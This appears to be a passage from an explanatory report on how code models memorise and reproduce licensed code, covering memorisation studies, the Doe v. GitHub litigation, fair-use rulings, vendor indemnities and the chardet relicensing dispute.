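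When a completion met the standard, the researchers asked the model for the licence. GPT-4o gave the right one 74% of the time and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 never did. Results were worse for copyleft code, where the 14 models together produced 25 strikingly similar copies of functions and identified the licence correctly for two, both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user who received one of the other 23 could not have learned from the model that the GPL or a similar licence applied. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies stop their models from giving licence information, but they had no direct evidence.

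### Copyleft code in permissive training sets

Some developers try to avoid this problem by training only on permissively licensed code. To check how well that works, Katzy and colleagues collected files from repositories under the GPL and a related licence, the AGPL, and looked for exact duplicates in six public training sets. They found 38 million among the sets' 514 million files. The Stack v1 and RedPajama were supposed to contain only permissively licensed code, yet 6.14% and 5.49% of their files matched. The share was lower, at 4.81%, in GitHub-Code, an unfiltered set.

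The number of matches may be higher or lower than the number of violations. A GPL project may lawfully include a file from an MIT project, and the same file will then appear in both places even if the filter worked perfectly. The comparison doesn't show which copy came first. It also misses files that differ by a single space and copyleft projects outside the researchers' sample.

The comments at the top of files are better evidence. About 2.07 million files in The Stack, or 0.78%, opened with a comment referring to a strong copyleft licence. The share was 0.05% in RedPajama and roughly 4–15% in the four unfiltered sets. Filtering therefore removed most of the openly labelled copyleft code but still left a large number of files. Katzy and colleagues report another 11 million comments that discouraged copying. That count is less reliable because one of their search phrases, "following conditions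 are met", also appears in the permissive BSD licences.

Much of the leakage comes from filters that rely on repository labels, as with Ben's copy. The makers of a later model, StarCoder2, checked individual files, and *LiCoEval* found no strikingly similar copyleft code in its output, which Xu and colleagues credit to the file-level check. But StarCoder2 produced only 13 strikingly similar completions in total, and two Qwen models that produced 20 and 17 also had none under copyleft, so luck could explain the result.

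### The same logic in different text

Text comparison can't find copies that a model has reworded, so Meeus and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, looked for them by running the code. They tested four open models: OLMo-3-32B, OLMo-3-7B, StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B. For each, they took functions of 10 to 50 lines from data that its developers had added late in training, and used another model to select those with meaningful logic that an owner might want to protect, such as business rules. They aimed for 5,000 functions per dataset but had fewer for Rust and Go. They prompted each model with a function's signature (its name and inputs) and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, without describing what the function should do.

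A coding agent then ran the original function and the models' versions on about ten varied inputs. Most real functions depend on other packages, files or network services, so the agent had to build stand-ins for them. It compared everything observable: returned values, errors, printed text, changes to data and calls to other services. The inputs had to exercise at least 80% of the lines in the original and produce at least two different results. The agent reached a conclusion for about 90% of the functions.

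A function counted as functionally memorised if it passed three conditions:

1. The model's version behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
2. Its BLEU score against the original was below 0.75.
3. The earlier version of the model did not reach the 80% level.

By this definition, the models had functionally memorised between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions, with rates of 1.0–3.4% for OLMo-3-32B, 0.7–2.8% for its smaller version and 0.3–0.5% for the two older models. Rates were highest for Rust and C, and about half as high for Java and Go. Near-verbatim memorisation, under the same counterfactual condition, was between 0.3% and 1.0%.

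In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities, which a model could hardly have guessed from the function's signature. OLMo-3-32B restructured the code completely, with a BLEU score of only 0.26, but its code matched the original's behaviour on 80% of the inputs. The earlier version of the model invented unrelated logic and matched on none.

An auditor who used only text comparison or only the execution test would miss most of what the other method finds. For OLMo-3-32B, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. Of the functions that text comparison flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original, often because the shared text was boilerplate or only part of the function matched.

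Running code takes two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues also tried using a language model to read both versions and judge whether they do the same thing. With false alarms limited to 1% of non-matching functions, the best judge found 68% of the true matches, compared with 26–29% for text measures. But only 1.97% of the functions in this test were true matches, so among 10,000 functions the judge would find about 134 of 197 and wrongly flag about 98 others. It could narrow a search, but its answers would need checking.

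The earlier version is an imperfect reference because the models trained on much more than the selected functions between the two versions, so some of the apparent memorisation may be a general improvement in coding. This objection is weak for a function full of arbitrary values but stronger for one whose name indicates its purpose. The figures also apply only to functions selected for their distinctive logic, not to code in general.

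Meeus and colleagues say that any leak of such a function would be a real intellectual property violation. That claim seems too strong for public code, since copyright does not protect behaviour, and even a close functional match may contain none of the original's protected expression. The finding matters more to a company whose private code has ended up in training data, because a model could leak its trading rules or moderation logic without reproducing any recognisable line of code.

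### Copied code in whole programs

The newest evidence concerns complete programs and comes from *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Meta released in October 2026. Coding agents received 186 written specifications, each based on a public GitHub repository. For each one, the agent started with an empty folder and had to build a program that passed hidden tests. It had no internet access, so it could not download the original. The median original had about 7,400 lines of code.

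Since the originals may well have been in the training data, the researchers measured how much of each result was a copy. They split the code into tokens and took every run of 12 consecutive tokens, moving forward one token at a time. If G is the collection of windows in the generated code and R the collection in the original, then

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

which is the share of the generated windows that also occur in the original. A window that occurs several times counts several times, up to the number of times it occurs in both.

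A file of 211 tokens has 211 − 12 + 1 = 200 windows. If an agent reproduces the file but changes one token in the middle, the 12 windows that include that token no longer match. The other 188 do, so containment is 94%. If it changes every twelfth token, 17 in all, no window matches and containment is zero, although 92% of the tokens are the same. High containment therefore requires long exact runs, and a model that reproduced Ana's code but renamed her variables would have containment close to zero.

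Thirteen models took part, with one attempt per task for this measurement. These five exceeded 50% on at least one repository:

| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.38% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.77% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.49% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.52% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.87% | 2 | 1 |

The highest score among the other eight was 33%. The 30 tasks are 16% of Claude Fable 5's total. Common idioms could not account for a whole program in which 98% of the 12-token runs also occur in the original, so in the highest-scoring cases the model had almost certainly memorised code from the original or a copy of it.

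Ability does not explain the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61.2% of the tasks, close to Fable 5's 65.3%, but its containment never exceeded 14.35%. Claude Opus 4.6 peaked at 33%, far below the later Opus 4.8. Differences in training data and methods presumably matter, but the benchmark can't show which ones. Meta's own Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest maximum, 11%, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test with the code Meta has published.

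Copying from the original didn't help much with the tests either. Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower on its high-containment tasks than on the rest, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. One possible reason is that the hidden tests follow the new specification, which an old repository may not satisfy exactly.

The researchers did not subtract a baseline for overlap that could come from standard code or from names and messages that the specification dictated. This matters more for a containment score of 20% than for one of 90%. The score also depends on how much the agent writes. If an agent copies 500 lines into a 1,000-line program, containment is about 50%, but if it copies 1,000 lines into a 10,000-line program, containment is about 10%, although the agent copied twice as much code. Containment also does not measure how much of the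 original the agent reproduced. The agents generally wrote much less code than the originals contained, so even a program copied almost entirely may include only part of the original.

The test shows that some of the most capable models of 2026 can write a program made mostly of code from a public repository, given only a description of its behaviour and no prefix to prompt them. It does not show that anybody broke a licence, because Ding and colleagues do not report containment by licence or say whether the agents reproduced the copyright notices. If the original was under the MIT licence and the agent included its notice, distributing the result might be entirely proper. *Doe v. GitHub*, a lawsuit over Copilot, has raised the question, among others, of whether a user is liable for unlabelled copies.

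### Why the rates cannot be compared

It would be easy to line up the results and conclude that reproduction has grown from almost nothing in 2021 to 16% in 2026. But the studies counted different things:

| Source | Unit | Prompt | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | One suggestion in daily work | Whatever the employee had typed | An overlap of 60 words or more that a person judged distinctive | 0.009% |
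| Xu and colleagues | One widely reused function | The file's opening comments, imports and global variables, and the function's name, inputs and description | Striking similarity | 0–2.17% |
| Meeus and colleagues | One function with distinctive logic | Signature and preceding code | Same behaviour in different text, absent from an earlier model | 0.3–3.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | One repository | A specification | Containment above 50% | 0–16% |

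The rate depends on the unit, even within one study. Copilot's 41 recitations were one in about 11,000 suggestions, but one for every ten weeks of use, because each user received more than 1,100 suggestions a week. Larger units also have more chances to contain a copy. If every function had an independent 1% chance of being a copy, a program with 100 functions would have a 63% chance of containing at least one copy. Containment above 50% is a much stricter condition than containing one copied function, so nobody can convert the rate for repositories into a rate for functions, or vice versa.

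Even if the studies used the same units, their prompts and choice of examples would differ. Xu and colleagues chose popular functions and supplied context from the original file, both of which make reproduction more likely. GitHub recorded whatever its staff were writing. A better estimate of how much copied code reaches real projects would need a sample of ordinary work with current coding agents, which none of these studies provides.

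### Reducing memorisation in training

The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates from the training data, as many developers do. Exact duplicates are easy to find and add little that is useful. But a model can still memorise the one remaining copy, and removing exact or near-exact text leaves in code that different people have written in different ways.

Those variants seem to matter for functional memorisation. Meeus and colleagues counted near-duplicates of Python functions in OLMo-3-32B's training data. They found that functions whose behaviour the model reproduced, but not their text, had an average of 83 semantic near-duplicates, meaning code that does nearly the same thing but is written differently. Functions the model didn't reproduce had an average of 14. Near-verbatim copying was associated with textual duplicates. The researchers therefore suggest removing semantic duplicates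 as well as textual ones.

They did not train a model that way, so the benefit is a prediction from a correlation. The drawbacks could be considerable. A developer would have to compare the meaning of every function with every other, at least approximately, and then discard many independently written solutions to the same task. A model may learn the general idea from seeing such solutions side by side. How to tell a useful variant from a harmful duplicate is still an open question.

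Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any single example can affect the trained model. Before each adjustment of the weights, the training program caps the size of every example's contribution and then adds random noise to the average. The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible trained models,

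P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, including Ana's function could make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, so the guarantee is almost useless.

Catal and colleagues fine-tuned six code models, with 1.3 billion to 13 billion weights, on 25 recent repositories, using ε values of 0.1, 1 and 10. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training snippet, drew five continuations and checked whether any matched the next 50 tokens. At ε = 10, the weakest setting, memorisation fell by about 70% for licence text and almost 100% for import statements, but only about 20% for control flow, the branches and loops that carry much of a program's logic. Stronger settings reduced it only slightly more. In practice, the noise reduces memorisation more than the formal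 guarantee implies, but it has the least effect on control flow, which may be the code that owners care about most.

Training with added noise slightly reduced the models' accuracy in predicting the next token. The researchers found no significant change in how often the models wrote working code, or in training time and energy. But with six models, their statistical test could detect a difference only if all six changed in the same direction, so it could easily have missed a modest loss. They also trained only a small set of added weights on a small dataset, so it remains unknown how this much noise would affect performance, training time and energy use when training a large model from scratch.

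Duplicates also weaken differential privacy. The guarantee covers one example, so if Ana's function occurs in three repositories, the effective ε for the three copies together is three times as large. A developer who wants meaningful protection would have to remove duplicates first.

If an audit finds memorised code after training, the developer can train the model further to avoid reproducing it. Meeus and colleagues tried two such methods and found that both made the model somewhat worse at coding. Training the model to prefer an equivalent rewrite gave better results than only penalising the memorised version. A filter that blocks matching output requires no retraining, but it leaves the memorised code in the weights.

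Xu and colleagues suggest training a model to predict a file's licence from its code, so that when it reproduces code it can also supply the licence. The licence notice is at the top of most files, but developers could move it to the end during training. They propose this for future work and have not tested it.

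## Who is liable when a model's output matches licensed code?

Suppose Dev's employer sells a product containing the function that matches Ana's, without her name or the GPL. Ana could allege infringement at three points. The model's developer copied her file to train on it, the trained model may contain a copy, and the model output a copy to Dev that the company then distributed. A court could find one of these lawful and another unlawful, and different people are responsible for each.

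| Act | Who could be liable | What they would probably dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Copying Ana's file to train the model | The model's developer | Whether the copying was fair use |
| Holding a copy in the model's weights | The developer, and anyone who hosts or downloads the weights | Whether weights can count as a copy at all |
| Producing the function and shipping it | The tool's provider, Dev and Dev's employer | Who made the copy, and whether it contains enough of Ana's protected expression |

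The tool's provider and the model's developer may be different companies. GitHub sells Copilot, for example, but OpenAI built the model behind Copilot's first version.

In the United States, Ana would have to register her copyright before suing anyone for infringement. If she registered only after the copying began, she generally could not claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. She would have to show what the copying of a free 20-line function had cost her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders* points out that *Doe v. GitHub*, the best-known lawsuit over machine-generated code, did not allege copyright infringement, and these rules may help explain why. The suit's main claim was that the companies had removed the programmers' names and licences.

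### What section 1202(b) forbids

Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, protects copyright management information (CMI), meaning the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms attached to a work. It prohibits intentionally removing or altering CMI without permission, and distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed its CMI.

The person must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement" (statute quoted in Contreras, 2026). In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software for estate agents dropped the identifying data stored in photographs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled against them because they could not show that the company knew losing the data would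 lead to infringement.

For an author who can meet these conditions, a claim under the section has advantages over an ordinary infringement claim. Courts have generally not required registration, and statutory damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub* assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one unlawful output, and that each output involved three violations because it left out the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. At the minimum rate, damages would be 1,200,000 × 3 × $2,500 = $9 billion. The plaintiffs offered this figure as an illustration, but it shows why the industry took the case seriously.

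### Doe v. GitHub in the trial court

Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in November 2022. They had published code on GitHub under open-source licences, and they said that Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI model that powered Copilot, reproduced such code without the notices those licences require.

One of their examples was isPrime, a function that tests whether a number is prime. The complaint called Copilot's version "substantially similar" to one in a JavaScript textbook. In a motion that HackerNoon republished, the defendants argued that by calling the output only similar, the plaintiffs had admitted that it was not a copy with its CMI removed.

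Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, including those for fraud and for interfering with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He let the main CMI claims continue. Early versions of Copilot had sometimes reproduced licence notices, and the complaint alleged that GitHub had then altered the product to stop this. Tigar thought it reasonable to infer that the companies had designed Copilot to remove CMI. But none of the plaintiffs had shown that Copilot had reproduced their own code, so they could not yet claim damages. They amended the complaint to add examples of Copilot reproducing their code.

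In January 2024 Tigar dismissed several state-law claims, such as unjust enrichment. He found that they protected essentially the same rights as federal copyright law, which overrides such claims (Sookman, 2024). He also dismissed the CMI claims because the outputs were not identical to the plaintiffs' code, but he allowed the plaintiffs to try again.

The plaintiffs tried again and cited research showing that language models memorise training data. Tigar was not persuaded, partly because the research was not specifically about Copilot and did not concern the plaintiffs' code. He dismissed the CMI claims for good in a ruling he unsealed on 5 July 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, GitHub Beat Digital Copyright Claims From Programmers* (2024) reported. The claims for breach of the open-source licences survived.

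### Must the copy be identical?

The word "identical" does not appear in section 1202(b). Trial judges added the requirement that copies be identical in cases where a rival's product merely resembled the claimant's. In *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone & Metal* (2020), for instance, a jeweller complained that a competitor sold similar rings without the jeweller's engraved mark. The court dismissed the claim because the competitor had made its own rings rather than copying the originals and removing the engraving. In 2023 a Texas court refused to require identical copies. Tigar acknowledged the disagreement and in September 2024 allowed an immediate appeal on the question. The Ninth Circuit agreed in December to hear it.

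The programmers relied on the statute's wording, context and purpose. An exact-copy rule would be easy to evade, since someone who pastes in Ana's function and deletes her name could escape liability by also renaming a variable. Even a photograph with the credit line cropped off is no longer identical to the original. The Authors Guild and three publishers' associations supported the programmers, according to the list of briefs in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*.

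The defendants replied that the focus on identity was a straw man. They argued that the plaintiffs had to show an actual removal from an existing work, and that the lack of identical copies was one sign that nothing had been removed. Authors Alliance (2025), which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, similarly told the court that the section covers exact copies and large excerpts but not new adaptations.

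Bersh (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, defends an identical-copy rule specifically for language models. Bersh argues that courts have applied the section's knowledge requirement so loosely that it no longer limits liability for these models. Restricting claims to exact matches would cover the cases in which the removal is clear and the developer could have avoided it.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision

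The appeal court heard *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* in February 2026 and affirmed the dismissal on 16 September. Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote the opinion for a panel of three.

The panel first held that the programmers had standing, meaning a real enough injury to bring the claim in a federal court, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution. This ruling helps future claimants, who may be unable to show what a model has already output to other users. Courts elsewhere may be stricter. In *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, a New York judge found that news publishers had no standing to bring a CMI claim. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported that the publishers' appeal was due for argument in March 2026.

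The programmers lost on the meaning of "remove or alter". They had said that Copilot predicts the most statistically likely continuation of a prompt. Miller reasoned that a tool working this way creates new works that never contained the CMI, so it has not removed anything from a copy of an existing work. According to the passage that CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes, the programmers had to allege facts showing that someone had removed or changed the notice on a copy of their work, not just that similar or derivative code lacked it.

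So the panel asked whether anyone had removed the information, and did not require the copy to be identical. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported the defendants, notes that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. A vendor who takes Ana's file, deletes the header and edits a few lines could still violate the section.

For language models, though, the panel's test may be harder to meet than Bersh's. Under Bersh's proposal, a model that reproduced Ana's function word for word without her notice could violate the section. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the claim despite an allegation that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies. Under its reasoning, an exact copy that a model assembles token by token would probably not be enough to show a violation without other evidence that someone had removed the notice.

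The panel used the phrase "new works" to explain why no CMI had gone missing from Copilot's output, not to find that the output is original. Because the programmers had not claimed infringement, the judges did not decide whether output that matches licensed code infringes copyright, whether training on public code is fair use, or whether users are liable for the code they accept.

### The claims that remain

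The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies had removed CMI while preparing the training data. The panel declined to consider this "input" theory because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not given the court enough notice that they wanted to pursue it.

Other claimants can still raise an input claim, which fits what some developers do better than the output theory did. The OpenCoder paper, for example, describes deleting copyright notices from the top of training files, which is literally removal from an existing copy. The knowledge requirement is still an obstacle. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a California judge held that training on books was fair use and then dismissed the CMI claim, because removing a notice cannot conceal an infringement if there is no infringement. An input claim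 may therefore depend on the outcome of the fair-use dispute.

Judges have so far ruled differently on such claims. In December 2025, a New York judge let plaintiffs proceed with claims that OpenAI had intentionally removed CMI (Sookman, 2025). A California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed CMI from its training data, but allowed the artist to amend it (Law360, *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*). One day after the GitHub decision, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who are suing over song lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026).

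Two contract claims in *Doe v. GitHub* were never part of the appeal. In one, the programmers say that the defendants broke the open-source licences by using the code without attribution. In the other, they say that GitHub sold their code, although its terms of service give it no right to sell what users upload.

Both claims are open to challenge. If training was fair use, the companies did not need the licences and can argue that they never accepted them. GitHub's terms also let it analyse users' code and improve its service, and GitHub can argue that Copilot is such an improvement. The programmers would also have to prove a loss on code they gave away. The ordinary deadline for asking the US Supreme Court to review the decision on the CMI claim is 15 December 2026, though an extension or a petition for rehearing would move it.

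### Does attribution still have legal force?

The programmers' side fears that a duty to give credit means little if a company can avoid it by using a model that never outputs the credit. A person who copies an MIT-licensed function and deletes the notice may violate section 1202(b), but there is apparently no violation when a model reproduces the same function without the notice, even though the author loses credit in both cases.

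The counterargument is that Congress prohibited removing credit but never created a general right to receive it. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, describes the lawsuit as an attempt to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. Mullin was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had supported the defendants. Chamber of Progress and CCIA's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) warned of a "super-copyright". If leaving out copyright management information (CMI) were enough for liability, people who write new code that happens to resemble old code could face large statutory damages for not crediting somebody they had never heard of.

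Saveri, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Appellants’ Reply Brief*, told the court that the programmers were not asking for such a right. But the programmers' theory would have come close to creating one, since they had no direct evidence of removal at the output stage beyond the missing notices and GitHub's changes to the product.

The industry groups have the better reading of the statute. The fear that attribution has lost its legal force also seems exaggerated, because under *Jacobsen v. Katzer* someone who ignores a licence's attribution condition can still be liable for ordinary copyright infringement. But the programmers are right about the practical effect. An infringement claim requires registration and can be met with a fair-use defence, and without early registration the damages may not cover the legal fees. Ana probably couldn't afford to bring such a claim, though a company like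 Entr'ouvert could.

### Is copying code for training fair use?

US judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. They are more sympathetic to a transformative use, which gives the material a new purpose or character.

Code gets somewhat less protection than fiction under this test because it is functional. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google could lawfully reuse about 11,500 lines of declarations from the Java platform so that programmers could apply their existing skills to phones. The case was about reusing an interface, not training a model, but AI companies can cite its reasoning about code.

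The early rulings on language models concern books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training was highly transformative and fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Anthropic's models gave users infringing copies, and Alsup said it would be a different case if they had.

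Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but his reason was that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful if claimants brought better evidence. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have since asked him for permission to appeal, pointing to the conflicting rulings.

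In their case against Anthropic, the music publishers asked the court to rule that the company infringed copyright in 499 lyrics by copying them both in training and in the answers of its model Claude. PayAuthors reported in October 2026 that the court had not ruled on this and had scheduled a hearing for 21 October.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was the first case in which a US appeals court ruled on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each case. Ross Intelligence was building a rival search engine. Its contractor supplied about 25,000 memos as training data, each pairing questions made from headnotes with passages from the decisions.

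On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. It affirmed a trial judge's finding that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, gave particular weight to Ross's aim of competing directly with Westlaw by using the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross's search engine showed users only passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy. Training can therefore infringe even if no user receives the copied text.

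It is uncertain how far the decision extends to coding models. Montgomery-Reeves called it "an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning extends beyond systems like Ross's. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect claimants in other AI cases to test this soon.

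Direct competition is the more important limit for code. A general coding model doesn't obviously compete with Ana's free function. A company that sells commercial licences for its GPL library has a better argument, because customers who can get a working equivalent from a model may stop paying. A court would still have to decide whether the company lost sales because protected expression was copied or just because the model can write useful programs.

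Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to another part of the decision, arguing that the merger doctrine, which leaves some short functions unprotected, should also have left the headnotes unprotected because many of them closely follow a judge's wording. The dispute matters to programmers because a court that readily finds creativity in a one-sentence summary might also find it in a nine-line function.

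A 2019 European Union directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work, including a computer program, to copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right in an appropriate way. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. It is doubtful whether the GPL's text alone would count, because it sets conditions on sharing the code and doesn't mention data mining.

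### Can a model contain a copy?

A court in Munich has held that a model's developer can be liable for its output. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. When GEMA's side entered simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a song, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics.

OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts but only reflect what they have learned from their training data as a whole. The court ruled against it on 11 November 2025. It reasoned that the weights contain the lyrics in a fixed form because simple prompts can reproduce them, even though the lyrics are spread across the weights as probabilities. The lyrics were too long for the match to be a coincidence. The court also found that the data-mining exception did not apply, because it covers copies made to analyse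 works, and permanently memorising a whole work goes beyond analysis.

This was a first-instance judgment and was open to appeal. If higher courts adopt its reasoning, it could easily apply to memorised code, because EU law gives the owner of a program control over copying it "in any form". It could also affect people who had no part in training the model. A company that downloads an open-weight model to run on its own computers would make another copy of whatever the model has memorised.

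The High Court in London had reached a different result a week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It held that an image model was not an "infringing copy" under UK law because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs used to train it. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, since the German court had clear evidence that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics at issue. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025.

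In the United States the question is unsettled. The US Copyright Office suggested in a 2025 report that the answer depends on whether a model has retained substantial protected expression from the works at issue. On that view Ana would have to prove that the model had memorised her function, not just that her file was in the training data.

### Who makes the copy that reaches the user?

The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had chosen the training data and operated the model, while the users had only entered simple requests. A user who pastes in half a file and asks for the rest might be in a different position.

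Under US law, liability depends on whose deliberate act caused the copying. In the lyrics case, Anthropic argues that its users perform that act, according to PayAuthors. Anthropic would then be like the owner of a photocopier, who is not automatically liable for what customers copy. The comparison is not close in Dev's case, because Dev asked for a function that parses durations and did not ask for Ana's. The model supplied the protected text, which makes the provider look more like a publisher than the owner of a copying machine. Sookman notes that the New York court, in its December 2025 ruling, allowed claims that OpenAI's outputs infringe copyright to go ahead. The court has not decided whether they do.

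Even if the user does the copying, the provider might be liable for contributing. The Supreme Court made that harder to prove in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026, ruling that a service provider is not liable for its users' infringement without evidence that it intended to contribute to it (Help Net Security, *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers*, 2026). General knowledge that Copilot sometimes reproduces licensed code would probably not be enough to show intent. But Cox supplied internet connections to people who chose what to download, and the ruling offers less protection to a provider whose own system generated the code.

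None of this protects Dev's employer. It reproduced the function in its product and distributed it, and copyright infringement does not require intent. In 1976, a US court found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", although it accepted that he had not copied the song deliberately. Harrison had heard the earlier song, however, whereas Dev had never seen Ana's file. Ana would argue that the function was copied from her file through the model, and the law does recognise indirect copying, such as copying from someone else's copy. It is still uncertain how a court would apply that to a language model.

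Ana would have to prove the link, and she may not be able to find out whether her file was in the training data. She would also have to show that the matching part was protected. Distinctive copies seem uncommon in everyday suggestions, and an open-source author has little reason to sue over a short one. The lawsuits described here all target AI companies, which have more money than most users and are responsible for far more copies. The risk to a user is therefore usually small, but greater for a company that ships large amounts of generated code, particularly if it competes with the original's owner.

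### What vendors' indemnities cover

Many vendors offer to take on part of this risk through an indemnity, a promise to defend a customer against a third party's legal claim and pay the resulting damages or settlement. In September 2023, Microsoft announced one for its paid commercial Copilot products, including GitHub Copilot. OpenAI announced its Copyright Shield for business customers that November, and Anthropic extended similar protection to commercial customers from January 2024. Vendors revise these terms, so a customer has to check the version in its own contract.

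The protection has usually applied to business plans and paid use of a model through a vendor's programming interface. People on free or individual plans have generally had none, including many students and volunteer maintainers of open-source projects, who are the least able to pay for a defence.

Customers must also use the vendor's safeguards. GitHub has made its protection conditional on setting a filter to block suggestions that match public code. The filter compares about 150 characters, so it can miss a copy with new variable names, as it might have missed Dev's. Dev's employer would still have met the condition, which depends on the setting and not on whether the filter caught the copy.

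OpenAI's terms have excluded cases where the customer knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe. A company that scans its code, finds Ana's function and ships it anyway may lose its protection. That risk could discourage some customers from scanning, although a customer who ignores obvious signs may lose the protection too.

The exclusions for changed code matter most to programmers. OpenAI's terms have excluded output that the customer modified or combined with other products, and Anthropic's have had similar exclusions. Programmers almost always edit a generated function or combine it with other code, so a literal reading of these terms could remove much of the protection for ordinary programming. A customer can argue that the exclusions should apply only where the change or combination caused the infringement, but getting the vendor to agree to that in writing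 beforehand would be safer.

Even a complete indemnity only pays for the claim. It does not give the customer a licence to Ana's code, so if a court orders Dev's employer to stop distributing the function, its engineers will have to replace it and send customers an update. A buyer of the company may still offer less because of the unlicensed code, even if nobody has sued. And if the employer publishes its product as open source, people who copy the function from it are not indemnified, because they have no contract with the AI vendor.

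## Can an AI rewrite remove a licence, and who owns the result?

If a court ordered Dev's employer to stop shipping Ana's function, its engineers would probably ask a model to write a replacement. A replacement with none of Ana's protected expression would be free of the GPL. Programmers can now try the same with entire libraries. The maintainer of chardet, a Python library that guesses how a text's letters were encoded as bytes, tried this in March 2026, and the library's original author objected.

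### The chardet dispute

Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a less restrictive variant of the GPL. Closed programs may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a modified version of the library must keep that version under the LGPL. Pilgrim withdrew from the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding it to the standard library, which comes with every copy of Python, but the LGPL ruled that out. Blanchard could not change the licence on his own, because other people owned the copyright in parts of the code.

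In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard describes how he got around this. In late February 2026 he listed his requirements, including the same name, the same public functions and no GPL or LGPL code. Claude Code wrote a new version in about five days while he directed and reviewed the work. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), he released it on 2 March as version 7.0.0, under the MIT licence. It was up to 41 times faster than version 6 and more accurate.

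Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and posted a complaint on the project's GitHub page, titled "No right to relicense this project". *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes the exchange. Pilgrim argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the LGPL code, and that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

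Blanchard admitted that he knew the old code well and that nobody had kept the two apart. But he said he had started with an empty repository, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and checked the result with JPlag, a plagiarism detector. It found at most 1.29% similarity between version 7 and the previous release. Earlier releases had mostly scored 80–93%.

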